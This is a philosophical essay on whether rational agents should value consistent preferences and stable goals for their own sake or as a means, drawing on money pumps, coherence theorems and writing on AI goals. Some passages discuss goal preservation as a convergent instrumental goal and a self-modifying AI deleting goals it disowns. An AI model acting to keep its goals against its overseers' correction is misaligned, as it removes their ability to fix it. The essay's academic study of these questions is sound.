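# Should a rational agent value consistent goals for their own sake or only as a means?

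## The question and the kinds of consistency it concerns

Decision theory and the philosophy of action both study agents, which are people, organisations, animals or machines that choose what to do based on what they believe and want. By the standards of both fields, an agent's wants should fit together. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should not prefer water to tea. Some writers also hold that an agent's goals should stay much the same from year to year unless the agent has a reason to change them.

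Consistency of this sort takes effort, and sometimes it requires the agent to give up something it wanted. Should a rational agent then value consistent preferences and steady goals for their own sake, or only because they help it get other things? Philosophers have given three answers. Some hold that consistency is worth having for its own sake, so an agent may sensibly give up other goods to get more of it. Others hold that it is only a means, and that an agent should want exactly as much of it as serves its other ends. Still others reject the choice and hold that consistency is a requirement of rationality, which binds an agent's attitudes whether or not the agent values it.

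The question is fairly academic for people, who can do little to change their wants just by deciding to. It becomes practical for an agent capable of self-modification, meaning it can change its own goals, reasoning or code, or build a successor. Such an agent must decide how much to value preserving its present goals, which is why much of the writing on the subject concerns artificial agents.

### Ends, means and expected utility

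The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces the difference between ends and means by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping others in time of need is good because it is good that they get what they need, and that may be good because it brings them pleasure. Eventually the answer has to be something whose goodness doesn't derive from the goodness of anything else. That thing has intrinsic value, and as far as this chain shows, everything before it has only extrinsic value.

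The encyclopedia is about what is good, but an agent's wants form the same kind of chain whether or not it wants good things. The chain ends in a terminal value, which the agent wants for its own sake. The earlier links are instrumental subgoals, which the agent wants only because it expects them to serve its terminal values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) calls terminal values "final goals" in *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper on the motives of advanced artificial agents, and later papers often use the same term.

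Ordinary speech hides the difference, since "I want to save my sister's life" and "I want to give my sister penicillin" use the same verb. Decision theory has a formula that brings it out:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o ranges over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability the agent gives to o if it does a, and U(o) measures how much the agent wants o. The sum is the action's expected utility. The agent computes it for each available action and takes the one with the highest value.

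The example of the sister comes from *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the goals of artificial agents. The sister has pneumonia. Her living has a utility of 1 and her dying a utility of 0. She has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. The expected utility of giving the drug is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, against 0.3 for withholding it. U assigns a value to her living but not to penicillin. The agent values the drug only because it believes, as represented in P, that the drug makes recovery more likely. If the agent came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, it would stop valuing the drug, but U would not change.

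Formally, a terminal value appears in the agent's utility function U, while a subgoal appears only in its beliefs about what leads to what. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the same convention, identifying an expected-utility maximizer's final goals with its utility function over outcomes.

An agent can value something terminally and still give it up when other values outweigh it. If saving the sister would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, her brother would weep and withhold the penicillin, but it would be odd to conclude that he had never valued her life for itself. The formula assigns utilities to complete outcomes, so her recovery followed by a black hole counts as a single outcome. Its utility is very low because the other things he values terminally outweigh her recovery.

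Subgoals do not appear in the bare formula, because actions there lead directly to outcomes. They return once the agent reasons through a network of causes. If some state B tends to produce C however B came about, the agent can save work by planning for B and then looking for a way to reach it. Yudkowsky's essay treats instrumental value as only a shortcut in computation, to be dropped wherever that regularity fails. Someone who wants to drive to a shop wants to get into the car, but does not tear the door off with a steam shovel to do it. An agent that values consistency purely as a subgoal should likewise drop it wherever it no longer leads to what the agent wants.

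The utility function U can assign value to consistent preferences, just as it can to a sister's recovery, because an outcome can include a description of what the agent itself will prefer. One such function is U(o) = V(o) + k × C(o), where V covers everything else the agent cares about, C(o) is 1 if the agent's preferences are consistent in outcome o and 0 if they are not, and k is the weight on consistency. The agent values consistency terminally if k is positive, but even if k is zero it may work hard at being consistent because it believes that consistent agents end up with more V. A positive k would not be outlandish, since the philosopher William Frankena's long list of intrinsic goods, reproduced in the encyclopedia, includes "harmony and proportion in one's own life".

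### Supergoals and subgoals

"Supergoal" is an older name for a terminal value in writing on artificial agents. Yudkowsky (2001) used it in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a study of how to design a benevolent AI, and called anything an agent wants as a means to its supergoals a "subgoal". He also used "parent goal" and "child goal" for any two neighbouring goals in a plan. Driving to work is a child of doing one's job, which is a child of making money. The same goal can therefore be both a parent and a child, but supergoals and subgoals differ in kind.

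A calculation in the study shows how desirability passes down such a chain. An agent rates doing A at 23.75 and not doing A at 8.94, so A is worth 14.81 to it. Some event E has an 83 per cent chance of leading to A, so its desirability is 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If one of the goals that A serves loses some of its value and the rating of doing A drops to 19, the worth of A falls to 10.06 and the desirability of E falls to 8.35, though nothing about E has changed.

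Yudkowsky's ideal was what he called a cleanly causal goal system, which contains only decisions, supergoals and beliefs. In such a system, a subgoal's desirability is just its expected contribution to supergoals, a property he named "leads-to-supergoal-ness". A potential goal that contributes nothing to the supergoals has no desirability, so it never competes with them.

He added that desirability usually passes along the whole chain, but not always. C may normally lead to B, and B may normally lead to A, while C never leads to A, in which case C inherits no desirability from A. Suppose that making one's preferences consistent usually makes one's plans run more smoothly, and that smoother plans usually get one more of what one wants. A particular reform might still achieve consistency by deleting the want that the plans were meant to satisfy. By the standards of that want, the reform has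 no instrumental value, even if such reforms generally help.

Yudkowsky also warned programmers never to promote one of their own subgoals to a supergoal in the machine. If they want an AI to improve itself because a better AI will do more good, they should give it that reason rather than make self-improvement a goal in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines the same error in reward learning, a family of methods for inferring what people want from what they choose. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, an assistant watching her cannot tell from this whether she wants the vegetables for themselves or for something they bring, and common methods fail to separate the two. The paper constructs a simple example in which an agent that treats the means as ends produces highly undesirable outcomes. Similarly, an observer cannot tell from an agent's consistent preferences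 alone whether the agent values consistency for its own sake or as a means.

### A test for telling them apart

An agent values consistency for its own sake if it would still give something up to be more consistent when the added consistency would bring it nothing else it cares about.

Suppose that an agent has the utility function above, and that a reform of its preferences is sure to make them consistent and would raise its expected V from 0.6 to 0.7. If k = 0, the agent should be willing to give up as much as 0.1 in utility for the reform, and it would look to a casual observer as if it valued consistency for its own sake. If the reform would instead leave V at 0.6, the same agent should give up nothing, while an agent with k = 0.05 should still be willing to give up as much as 0.05. Many agents will value consistency both as a means and for its own sake, and the amount they would give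 up when the reform leaves V unchanged measures the latter.

The test derives from one that the English philosopher G. E. Moore proposed in 1903. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore advised his readers to consider which things they would judge good if those things existed in absolute isolation. Consistency cannot be tested this way, because it cannot exist without some preferences or goals to be consistent. The test used here therefore holds everything else constant instead of removing it, which serves the same purpose.

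The test is harder to apply to a real agent than to state. "Everything else" has to include the less obvious benefits, such as peace of mind or a reputation for reliability, or a subgoal will be mistaken for a terminal value. Rules of thumb cause a subtler confusion. Yudkowsky gives the example of a traveller who always leaves for the airport thirty minutes early, even on days when the extra time looks wasted. The traveller does not love waiting in airports. The rule is useful over many journeys because something unforeseen might go wrong on any of them, and because the traveller does not reconsider it each morning. An agent could follow a policy of consistency in the same way and accept losses in cases where it seems useless. The test must therefore hold fixed the expected result of the whole policy as well as that of the case at hand.

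Asking the agent directly may not help much either, at least if the agent is human. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* observes that people keep no full record of how one value came to depend on another. They have to work it out from hypothetical questions like "would you do X if Y?", which can mislead.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether language models value some things as means to others. It used twenty small scenarios, each with two starting states, two final states and stated probabilities of passing from each start to each ending. One starting state might lead to the good ending 70 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. If a model values the starting states only for where they lead, and rates the good ending 1 and the bad one 0, it should rate the starts 0.7 and 0.2. The paper reports that the models' ratings fit this pattern increasingly well, and takes this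 as a sign that they value some things instrumentally. The experiment did not concern consistency, but a similar one could use states of the model's own preferences as the starting states.

A more basic limit of the test is that it separates wanting consistency as an end from wanting it as a means, but an agent that regards consistency as a requirement of rationality may do neither. Such an agent might refuse to say what it would give up for consistency, much as a person who checks a proof for contradictions does not see the time spent as a trade for a consistent proof.

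### Five things called consistency

"Consistency" can mean several things, and an argument for one kind may not support another. In *Position: Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues distinguish six notions of moral consistency alone, and argue that inconsistency is sometimes justified under each. Five kinds of consistency matter to the question of whether it is an end or a means.

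Beliefs are consistent if they could all be true together and, where they come in degrees, if they obey the laws of probability. The brother in the penicillin case thinks that if his sister gets the drug, she has a 0.9 probability of living and a 0.1 probability of dying. If he had assigned 0.9 and 0.3, which add up to more than 1, the formula would still give a number, but it would not be an expected utility. This kind of consistency gets the least attention below, because beliefs can be judged against the facts in a way that wants may not be.

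Preference consistency concerns preferences held at one time. *consistencies as meta preferences*, an essay on how to find out what people really want, gives the example of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so will spend a lot on taxis. No utility function can represent these preferences, because San Jose would need a higher number than Berkeley, Berkeley a higher one than San Francisco, and San Francisco a higher one than San Jose. Such cyclic preferences also expose an agent to money pumps, which are series of trades that leave it where it began but with less money. So the expected-utility formula describes only agents whose preferences are already fairly consistent. An agent with cyclic preferences has no U by which to judge what consistency is worth to it, and some of the later disputes depend on this.

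The essay then adds that the traveller's constant movement makes sense if they live in Berkeley, work in San Francisco and like to spend weekends in San Jose. In that case, the apparent cycle among three cities is an orderly set of preferences about where to be at which time.

An agent's ends and means are consistent when what it plans to do fits what it is after. In another of Yudkowsky's illustrations, a man is driving to a supermarket to buy chocolate when he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. If he drives on, still wanting only chocolate, his plan no longer fits his end. His plan would also fail to fit his end if he intended to get the chocolate and believed he must drive to get it, but did not intend to drive. Taking suitable means to one's ends is called means-rationality. Many philosophers discuss failures like these as breaches of coherence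 requirements, which are supposed rules that forbid certain combinations of attitudes.

Goal preservation, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity, is consistency of terminal values over time, including through changes that the agent makes to itself. An agent's immediate wants can still vary with its circumstances. A person who stops wanting lunch after eating it has not changed goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists goal preservation among the instrumental goals that many different agents would share, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future self still pursues it.

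Finally, an agent's goals are consistent under reflection if the agent examines them and does not judge any of them undesirable. A man who has a steady craving for cigarettes but wishes he didn't lacks this kind of consistency, though he may have all the other kinds on the list.

An agent can have one of these kinds of consistency without another, and the clearest examples involve preferences and goals. An agent that has always preferred A to B, B to C and C to A has preserved its goals perfectly, but its preferences at any one time are inconsistent. A second agent might rank the options A, B, C in the first week, B, C, A in the second and C, A, B in the third, and then start again. Its preferences within any given week are consistent and a utility function represents them, but its ranking changes every week.

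An observer who pooled three weeks of the second agent's choices would find that it preferred A to B in two of the weeks, B to C in two, and C to A in two. These majorities form the same cycle as the first agent's preferences, so the pooled choices would not show which of the two faults an agent had.

The cases also show that the kinds of consistency can conflict. The agent with cyclic preferences can remove the cycle only by giving up at least one preference it has always had. If those preferences are what it most basically wants, then more preference consistency means less goal preservation, and advice to value consistency doesn't tell the agent what to do unless it specifies which kind.

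### Consistency under reflection

Yudkowsky (2001) distinguished this last kind from ordinary inconsistency in a mailing-list message of 1 June 2001, *Re: Progress: What does it mean to you?* He had been saying that the human goal system is not consistent under reflection, and another list member, Lee Corbin, asked how that improved on simply calling it inconsistent. Yudkowsky replied that a goal system is plainly inconsistent when the same future has two different desirabilities, depending on how someone frames the question. The brother is inconsistent in this sense if he approves of a drug that saves nine patients in ten but rejects one that loses one patient in ten. A goal system is inconsistent under reflection when the agent regards parts of it as undesirable.

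The message then claims that a "seed AI", Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed to understand and improve itself, must be consistent under reflection, because otherwise "it won't stay inconsistent for long". Presumably this is because an agent that can edit its own goals can delete any goal it disowns, whereas a smoker who disowns his craving is stuck with it.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* turns this into a design requirement that the goal system must hold up under its own evaluation. On this view, a programmer who writes a craving for ice cream into such a machine's code has only told it that she thinks it should crave ice cream. If the rest of the system judges that to be a poor reason, the craving will not last. Yudkowsky concedes that this is circular, since the system is judging itself, and he thinks some of the circularity may be impossible to remove.

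As it stands, this is a claim about which goal systems last, and it implies nothing about whether consistency is worth having. When an agent disapproves of one of its own goals, something also has to determine whether the disapproval or the goal gives way, and the message, only a few lines long, does not cover this. The smoker could in principle end the conflict by dropping his disapproval and keeping the craving.

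According to *consistencies as meta preferences*, an agent's meta-preferences (its preferences about which preferences to have) settle such cases. The essay considers someone who wants a certain amount of company in an average week. One could treat this as an error, on the view that a person either wants company or does not; as a genuine preference about an average; or as a by-product of a deeper want, such as a feeling of connection, which virtual friends or a drug might also satisfy. Each treatment does harm if applied to everything: the first leaves a person with no preferences, the second counts every passing mood as a true value, and the third reduces a life to a few simple quantities. The essay argues that consistency cannot determine which treatment is right, because what counts as consistent depends on which preferences one has already decided to call true. Someone whose favourite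 film varies with their mood, and who would like more control over their moods but not an end to them, has changing preferences that they themselves approve of.

Consistency under reflection also permits worse cases than films. An agent with cyclic preferences satisfies the condition if it has no wish to be rid of the cycle. If it has a reason to break the cycle, that reason must come from somewhere else, and the obvious candidate is what the agent loses by keeping the cycle.

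## Why consistent preferences are useful, and when they are not

An agent with cyclic preferences can lose money because of them, even if it sees nothing wrong with the cycle. Decision theorists illustrate this loss with a money pump, and it is the usual reason for treating consistent preferences as a good subgoal.

### A money pump, trade by trade

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 unit of money to swap any item for one it prefers. It starts with A and 10 units. A trader offers it C in return for A and 1 unit, and it accepts because it prefers C. The trader then offers B in return for C and 1 unit, and finally A in return for B and 1 unit. The agent accepts both offers for the same reason, and ends up with A again and only 7 units.

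| Trade | Item held afterwards | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | 10 |
| A for C | C | 9 |
| C for B | B | 8 |
| B for A | A | 7 |

The agent holds A again and is 3 units poorer, though it preferred the result of every trade to what it had before. Its preferences have not changed, so the trader can repeat the trades. After three rounds, the agent has A and 1 unit left.

*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a reference page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the same example with apples, pears and quinces. The agent there also prefers any fruit to none and could buy fruit with its money. Losing 3 units is therefore bad for the agent, because the money would have bought more of what it wants.

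So an agent that doesn't value consistency for its own sake still seems to have a reason to break the cycle. If it dropped its preference for C over A, it would refuse the first trade and keep its 3 units.

### Does the agent have to fall for it?

A money pump works only if the agent pays for each swap, fails to look ahead, and meets someone who offers the right trades in the right order.

It's fairly safe to assume that the agent will pay to swap, but that doesn't guarantee a large loss. An agent that prefers C to A would presumably pay something to trade A for C, but perhaps only a thousandth of a unit, so a full round of three swaps would cost it three thousandths. If it won't pay anything, it loses no money.

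Foresight makes more difference. Suppose the agent knows that all three trades are coming and can reason backwards from the last one, a method called backward induction. Once it holds B it will pay for A, so accepting B means ending up with A. It prefers C to A, so it will refuse to give up C. It therefore accepts the first trade, pays 1 unit for C and stops, with something it prefers to what it had.

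A better-designed series of choices catches this agent too. Let it know in advance that it will face the following:

1. Take A at a price of 1 unit and stop, or go on.
2. Take B for nothing and stop, or go on.
3. Take either A or C for nothing.

Here the agent loses money because it looks ahead. At the last step it would take C, since it prefers C to A. Going on at the second step would therefore lead to C, so the agent would take B, which it prefers. Going on at the first step would then lead to B, so the agent pays 1 unit to get A immediately, although it could have had A for nothing by going on twice.

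In an essay on why people who doubt that there are objective moral truths should bother with systematic ethics, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a way to avoid money pumps called resolute choice. The agent asks which item it would pick if offered all three together, plans to get that item, and sticks to the plan. If it settles on A, it refuses the first trade in the original pump, and in the harder series it continues twice and takes A without paying. But at the last step it has to pass up C, which it prefers to A. Johan Gustafsson, who wrote a 2022 book on money pumps, objects that it is irrational to keep a commitment that goes against one's later preferences, but Carlsmith doesn't accept this.

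Whoever is right about rationality, a resolute agent with cyclic preferences keeps its money by sticking to its plans. This weakens the case for consistent preferences as a subgoal, because a means is less valuable when an easier one achieves the same result.

Resolute choice depends on knowing what the options will be. In one of Carlsmith's examples, someone choosing between chocolate and vanilla takes chocolate, then learns that there is also strawberry and pays to switch to vanilla. He contrasts this with someone who swaps a circus ticket for an opera ticket, learns that the star is ill, and pays to swap back. The opera-goer has learned something about how good the opera will be, whereas the ice-cream buyer has learned only that another flavour exists. An agent that often discovers new options in this way can keep returning to options it has already rejected, despite its plans.

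An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money to an ordinary price list. Carlsmith thinks that people rarely meet a strict money pump in real life, which seems right if a money pump requires someone who sets out to build one. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines a software assistant that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 would have bought. The assistant favors having a membership, a better membership and more money for its user, but weights them differently in different comparisons. The mistake costs the user $52 a year, and the gym need not have intended it.

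Inconsistency can also waste effort without any trade. Grace compares an inconsistent agent to a company that goes through three chief executives, one of whom expands into textiles while the next cuts everything outside the core business. If such a company has rivals, it may not last. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, suggests that competition may over time select for agents that behave as if they were maximizing something, even if nobody designed them that way. That would explain why consistent agents are common, but an agent deciding whether to make its preferences consistent still has to consider how much competition it faces.

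### Going in circles on purpose

The commuter who takes taxis between Berkeley, San Francisco and San Jose also pays to go in a circle, and has good reasons to. In a similar example from Grace, a traveller pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller simply wanted to visit Paris, though the airline could claim to have used them as a money pump.

However, adding detail to the options, such as the day of the week, can make any cycle of preferences disappear. The agent in the money pump could say that it likes having A after B, C after A and B after C, and that it enjoyed the trades.

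Carlsmith reports a harder case from the philosopher Johann Frick. Someone prefers having a moderately happy child to having none, and prefers having none to having a very happy child who needs a very expensive operation. But if they had a moderately happy child and the operation was available, they would be obliged to pay for it, and so would prefer to. Believing the operation doesn't exist, they pay to become pregnant. They then learn that it does exist and pay to sign up for it. Finally, they learn that the pregnancy hasn't begun and pay to avoid it. After three payments they are childless, as they were at the start, but it is hard to say which payment was irrational.

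A defender of transitivity can reply that the options differ morally, because having a moderately happy child when no operation exists is different from having one and shirking a duty to pay for the operation. But an imagined opponent in Carlsmith's essay worries that defenders will keep redescribing cases this way, so that transitivity constrains preferences only when they want it to.

There has to be some limit on redescription, and the best candidate is the agent's own meta-preferences. A commuter who saw a full account of the week's travel, including the fares, would do it all again. If the pumped agent is like most traders, it would look at its own account and prefer to have kept A and the 3 units. The two differ in what they think of the whole loop, which an observer can't detect from the trades alone.

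This is a significant concession for anyone who uses money pumps to diagnose inconsistency, because a pump shows that an agent is losing something only if the agent cares about where it ends up and how much money it has left. It is less of a problem for the idea of consistency as a subgoal, since an agent that approves of the loop has no loss to avoid. Still, an agent may have no view about the loop, or its meta-preferences may also form a cycle. In those cases there may be no fact yet about whether it is inconsistent.

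### Shah, Grace and the twitching robot

On Grace's account, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that any creature's behaviour can be redescribed as maximizing a utility function, even if the creature only twitches on the ground. The function assigns 1 to whatever the creature actually does, given the entire history of the world so far, and 0 to anything else. Maximizing expected utility therefore rules out no behaviour, so the fact that an agent does it can't show that the agent pursues goals in any ordinary sense.

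Shah was answering people who argued that advanced AI systems would have to be consistent, and would therefore pursue goals in a way that might be dangerous. But his argument also casts doubt on consistency as a subgoal, because if every agent already counts as consistent, no agent has anything to gain by becoming consistent.

One of Grace's two replies is that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, while the dispute is about what is likely. A consideration can make some behaviour much less probable without ruling it out. Ronny Fernandez argues similarly in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calling Shah's argument technically sound but saying it leaves out an important connection between consistency and goals.

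Her other reply, which is more useful here, is that consistency depends on an agent's internal preferences as well as its behaviour. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy sitting there. The other couple can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from the street, but the second couple have a problem to solve and will probably drive off once they solve it. Likewise, a robot might twitch because it wants to make exactly those movements or because its wants conflict, and it has something to gain from reform only in the second case.

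If an agent is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, Grace expects reform to lead it to settle on a figure such as twelve. She thinks it very unlikely that the agent would end up craving one particular sequence of red and blue balls, or something unrelated like a ride on a dolphin. The reformed agent would want much the same things as before and waste less in getting them, so it would probably seem more goal-directed to an onlooker.

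Shah and Grace can both be right, since Grace agrees that a consistent twitching robot is possible and claims only that few agents would reform themselves into one. I am more cautious about her prediction, which she offers as a guess. She also says that nobody knows how strong the pressure towards consistency is. That pressure could have acted on humans for hundreds of thousands of years, yet in the Allais paradox, a well-known set of gambles, people still make choices that no expected-utility calculation can reproduce. She adds that humans may be a poor guide to machines, which have sometimes done quickly what took human evolution and culture a very long time.

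### Would an inconsistent agent have reason to reform?

Grace's argument assumes that an agent with conflicting preferences will want to resolve them, though in a footnote she doubts whether it should want this by its own standards. In the money pump, for example, the agent prefers C with 9 units of money to A with 10, B with 8 to C with 9, and A with 7 to B with 8. It also prefers more money to less, so it prefers A with 10 to A with 7, which completes a cycle. The usual advice is to keep the preference for more money and give up one of the others, but the agent could just as well conclude that going from 10 units to 7 is good, since it prefers the result of each trade to what it had before. AI Impacts lists this as one way the pressure to be consistent can fail.

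An inconsistency can also spread to an agent's other preferences. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a book and 10 coins, and also between the same book and 12 coins. It should then be indifferent between 10 coins and 12. If it has 12 coins, it can treat 10 of them as equal to the book, and the book as equal to 12 coins, which gives it the equivalent of 14 coins. It can repeat this step indefinitely. If everything else it wants has a price in coins, its preferences imply that all of it is equally good. Such an agent could use the same reasoning to justify becoming either more or less consistent.

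In practice, agents don't act on everything their preferences imply, and Grace guesses that inconsistent creatures often do want to reform. There is also a better reason to put the preference for money ahead of the cycle. Most agents use money for many things besides A, B and C. If the agent's other preferences are consistent, they all count against losing 3 units, while the preference for C over A matters only when those two items are on offer. The agent can use these other preferences to judge the cycle by what it costs. This gives it a reason to repair a local inconsistency, but an agent whose preferences are inconsistent throughout has no such reason, because it has no consistent set of preferences to judge by.

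### How much consistency the argument supports

Avoiding cycles is a modest demand. Many writers have wanted more from money pumps, namely that an agent should maximize expected utility. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern states what this takes. An agent's preferences over lotteries, meaning gambles with known odds, fit the expected-utility formula if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

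- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent finds one at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

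Writers on AI safety have often claimed that "coherence theorems" show that an agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, which is one that does worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about, and better in none. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve losses. Dutch book arguments do involve bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but its premises include complete and transitive preferences.

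Thornley directs most of his criticism at completeness. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. But they may well still have no preference, in which case they have what he calls a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete.

An agent with such gaps may be vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose it can keep the egg, or give it up for a choice between the album and the egg minus a dollar. It has no preference between the egg and the album, so it may give up the egg. It also has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so it may then choose the latter and lose a dollar. But its preferences don't force it to do so. Thornley's agent never chooses something worse than an option it has already turned down, so after giving up the egg, it takes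 the album. He shows that if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, and it knows the coming trades and can reason backwards, this policy never requires it to act against a preference. The agent avoids every money pump of this kind while keeping the gap in its preferences.

In the discussion under Thornley's essay, Shah offered a small theorem about how much an agent would pay to move from one situation to another. If no round trip makes the agent pay money overall, then an agent that would pay 2 units to move from X to Y and 1 unit to move from Y to Z must demand at least 3 units to move from Z back to X. Avoiding money pumps therefore does impose some order on the agent's preferences. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, which is much weaker than requiring the agent to maximize expected utility. Shah had already said that the theorem assumes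 completeness, so by the end they disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

Later work has not established the stronger claim. *Let’s look for coherence theorems* states it more precisely, proves it false in general and looks for variants that might hold. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann's remark that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory, and represents an agent with incomplete preferences by a family of utility functions instead of one. *Math for AI safety* still presents money pumps as a reason to expect agents that maximize utility, but identifies the classical picture's assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious drawback.

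An agent that values consistency only as a means should therefore aim for less than full conformity to expected utility theory. It has some reason to remove preference cycles that it is likely to act on. If its preferences are merely incomplete, it may only need to remember which options it has turned down.

### What it costs to break a cycle

Advocates of money-pump arguments sometimes describe consistency as free money, since the agent only has to stop wasting what it has. Carlsmith used to like this argument and now doubts it, because breaking a cycle means giving up a preference. If an agent prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B, it goes against one of these preferences whichever option it stops at. It may care more about each of them than about a dollar.

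His main example comes from population ethics. It starts with a world of 100 people with very good lives, each at a welfare level of 99. A second world raises those people to 100 and adds a million lizards whose lives are barely worth living, at level 1. This looks better than the first world, because everyone who already existed is better off and the added lives are worth living. A third world has the same people and lizards, all at level 2. This looks better than the second, because total welfare rises from 1,010,000 to 2,000,200, the average roughly doubles, and welfare is perfectly equal. Yet most people would prefer the first world to the third, in which every life is barely worth living.

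Someone with all three preferences has a cycle. To break it, they must either accept the lizard world or deny that one of the two steps was an improvement, and both options are unappealing. Carlsmith doubts that the prospect of saving some money should settle the matter. He suggests that someone who wants power and money might well gain more by practising public speaking or going for a jog than by making their preferences consistent. He also denies that a brute preference for consistency is an adequate reason to do systematic ethics.

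His deeper complaint is that the money pump argument appeals to a gain in utility, but an agent with cyclic preferences has no utility function, so it is unclear what such a gain would mean for it. The agent could become any of several consistent agents, all of which would like the extra dollar, but this doesn't settle which one it should become. I think this is right about agents that are inconsistent throughout, though it has less force when the cycle is a small part of an otherwise orderly set of wants.

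Carlsmith still expects a great many problems for anyone who tries to live by intransitive preferences. Suppose someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes and grapes to apples. One lottery gives an even chance of apples or pears, and another gives an even chance of oranges or grapes. The first seems better, since apples beat oranges and pears beat grapes. But the second also seems better, since grapes beat apples and oranges beat pears. The person has no idea which to choose, even though no trader is involved. Problems like this count against intransitive preferences, along with any money lost.

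### When consistency is worth its price

Consistency is a good subgoal, then, when the loss an agent can expect to avoid by it exceeds the cost of checking for inconsistencies and repairing them. As a rough formula, the agent should go ahead if

N × p × L > K + R

where N is the number of relevant choices it will face, p is the chance that any one of them completes a costly loop, L is the loss from a loop, K is the cost of checking and R is the cost of repair. L should include wasted effort and muddled decisions as well as money. R should include whatever the agent loses by giving up a preference it cares about. If a cheaper safeguard is available, such as sticking to plans, only the losses that would get past the safeguard count on the left.

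The loss can be small when the inconsistency is small. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates the loss for beliefs. Let D be the largest gap, across all events, between the probability a predictor gives now and the probability it expects to give after updating. Under the paper's betting rules, a bettor can be certain of taking at most D/(1 + D) of the predictor's wealth. That is about 1 per cent for a gap of 0.01 and about 9 per cent for a gap of 0.1. The total loss from a preference cycle has no such ceiling, because it depends on how many times the agent goes round the cycle.

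Checking preferences for consistency takes more work as the number of options grows. An agent with a strict preference between every two options only needs to check them in threes, because any longer cycle includes three options that form a cycle themselves. Ten options make 120 trios, and a thousand make more than 166 million. Faster methods exist, but they don't help an agent that can't list its preferences. Beliefs are even harder to check. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) finds that checking small groups of statements for consistency is manageable, while checking all of them together is a notoriously hard computational problem. An agent with limited resources would do better to check the comparisons it makes most often.

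A program that buys parts for a factory might prefer steel grade A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it makes 10,000 swaps a day, and 1 in 100 completes a loop and wastes 3 units, it loses 300 units a day. An engineer could find and fix the fault for 2,000 units. The factory would also give up a preference for one grade over another that was worth perhaps 50 units, so the repair would pay for itself within a week.

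Suppose a woman has the three preferences about people and lizards and, generously, a one in a million chance each year of meeting someone who can charge her $1,000 for going round the cycle. Her expected loss is a tenth of a cent a year. To avoid it, she would have to spend months reading population ethics and then give up a firm belief about which worlds are better. She may have other reasons to do this, but the money she would save is far too little to justify it.

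## Valuing consistency for its own sake

The woman with the cyclic preferences about people and lizards might spend those months reading population ethics anyway. If someone told her that she would save only a tenth of a cent a year, she could answer that she never did it for the money and doesn't want preferences that go round in a circle. She would then be valuing consistency for its own sake, and the size of her losses would be irrelevant to her reason.

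### Why someone might want it

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, describes himself in much this way in a passage that Carlsmith quotes. Soares notices that he cares more about the people close to him, but he also cares about fairness and disapproves of caring more for some people because of "a trivial coincidence of time and space". He adds that "when I look upon myself and find inconsistencies, I care about resolving them".

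This is hard to dispute as a report of what someone values. If Soares's chain of reasons ends at consistency, the fact that consistency gets him nothing further is not an objection.

Soares's wish for consistency led him to examine the conflict between fairness and his stronger feelings for his friends, but it didn't tell him how to resolve it, so he relied on his other values. He could have stopped caring about fairness. He sided with it because those feelings seemed to him an accident of evolution, while fairness seemed to be something he valued more deeply. He allows that other people might decide differently.

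Some people instead claim that, for an agent that could choose its values, not valuing consistency would be like not valuing logic. The comparison has some merit, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Someone who accepts one can no longer use logic to rule anything out. The agent with two prices for the same book was in a similar position.

However, most people reason logically because they want to believe what is true, or because they think they have to follow logic whether they like it or not, and few do it because they love valid arguments. The comparison could therefore support treating consistency as a means or a requirement just as well as an end. Wants also differ from statements, since someone can want both to go to a party and to stay at home, but it can't be both raining and not raining. Some people say they value breadth of perspective and flexibility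 well above internal consistency, which may be unwise but doesn't look like a mistake in logic.

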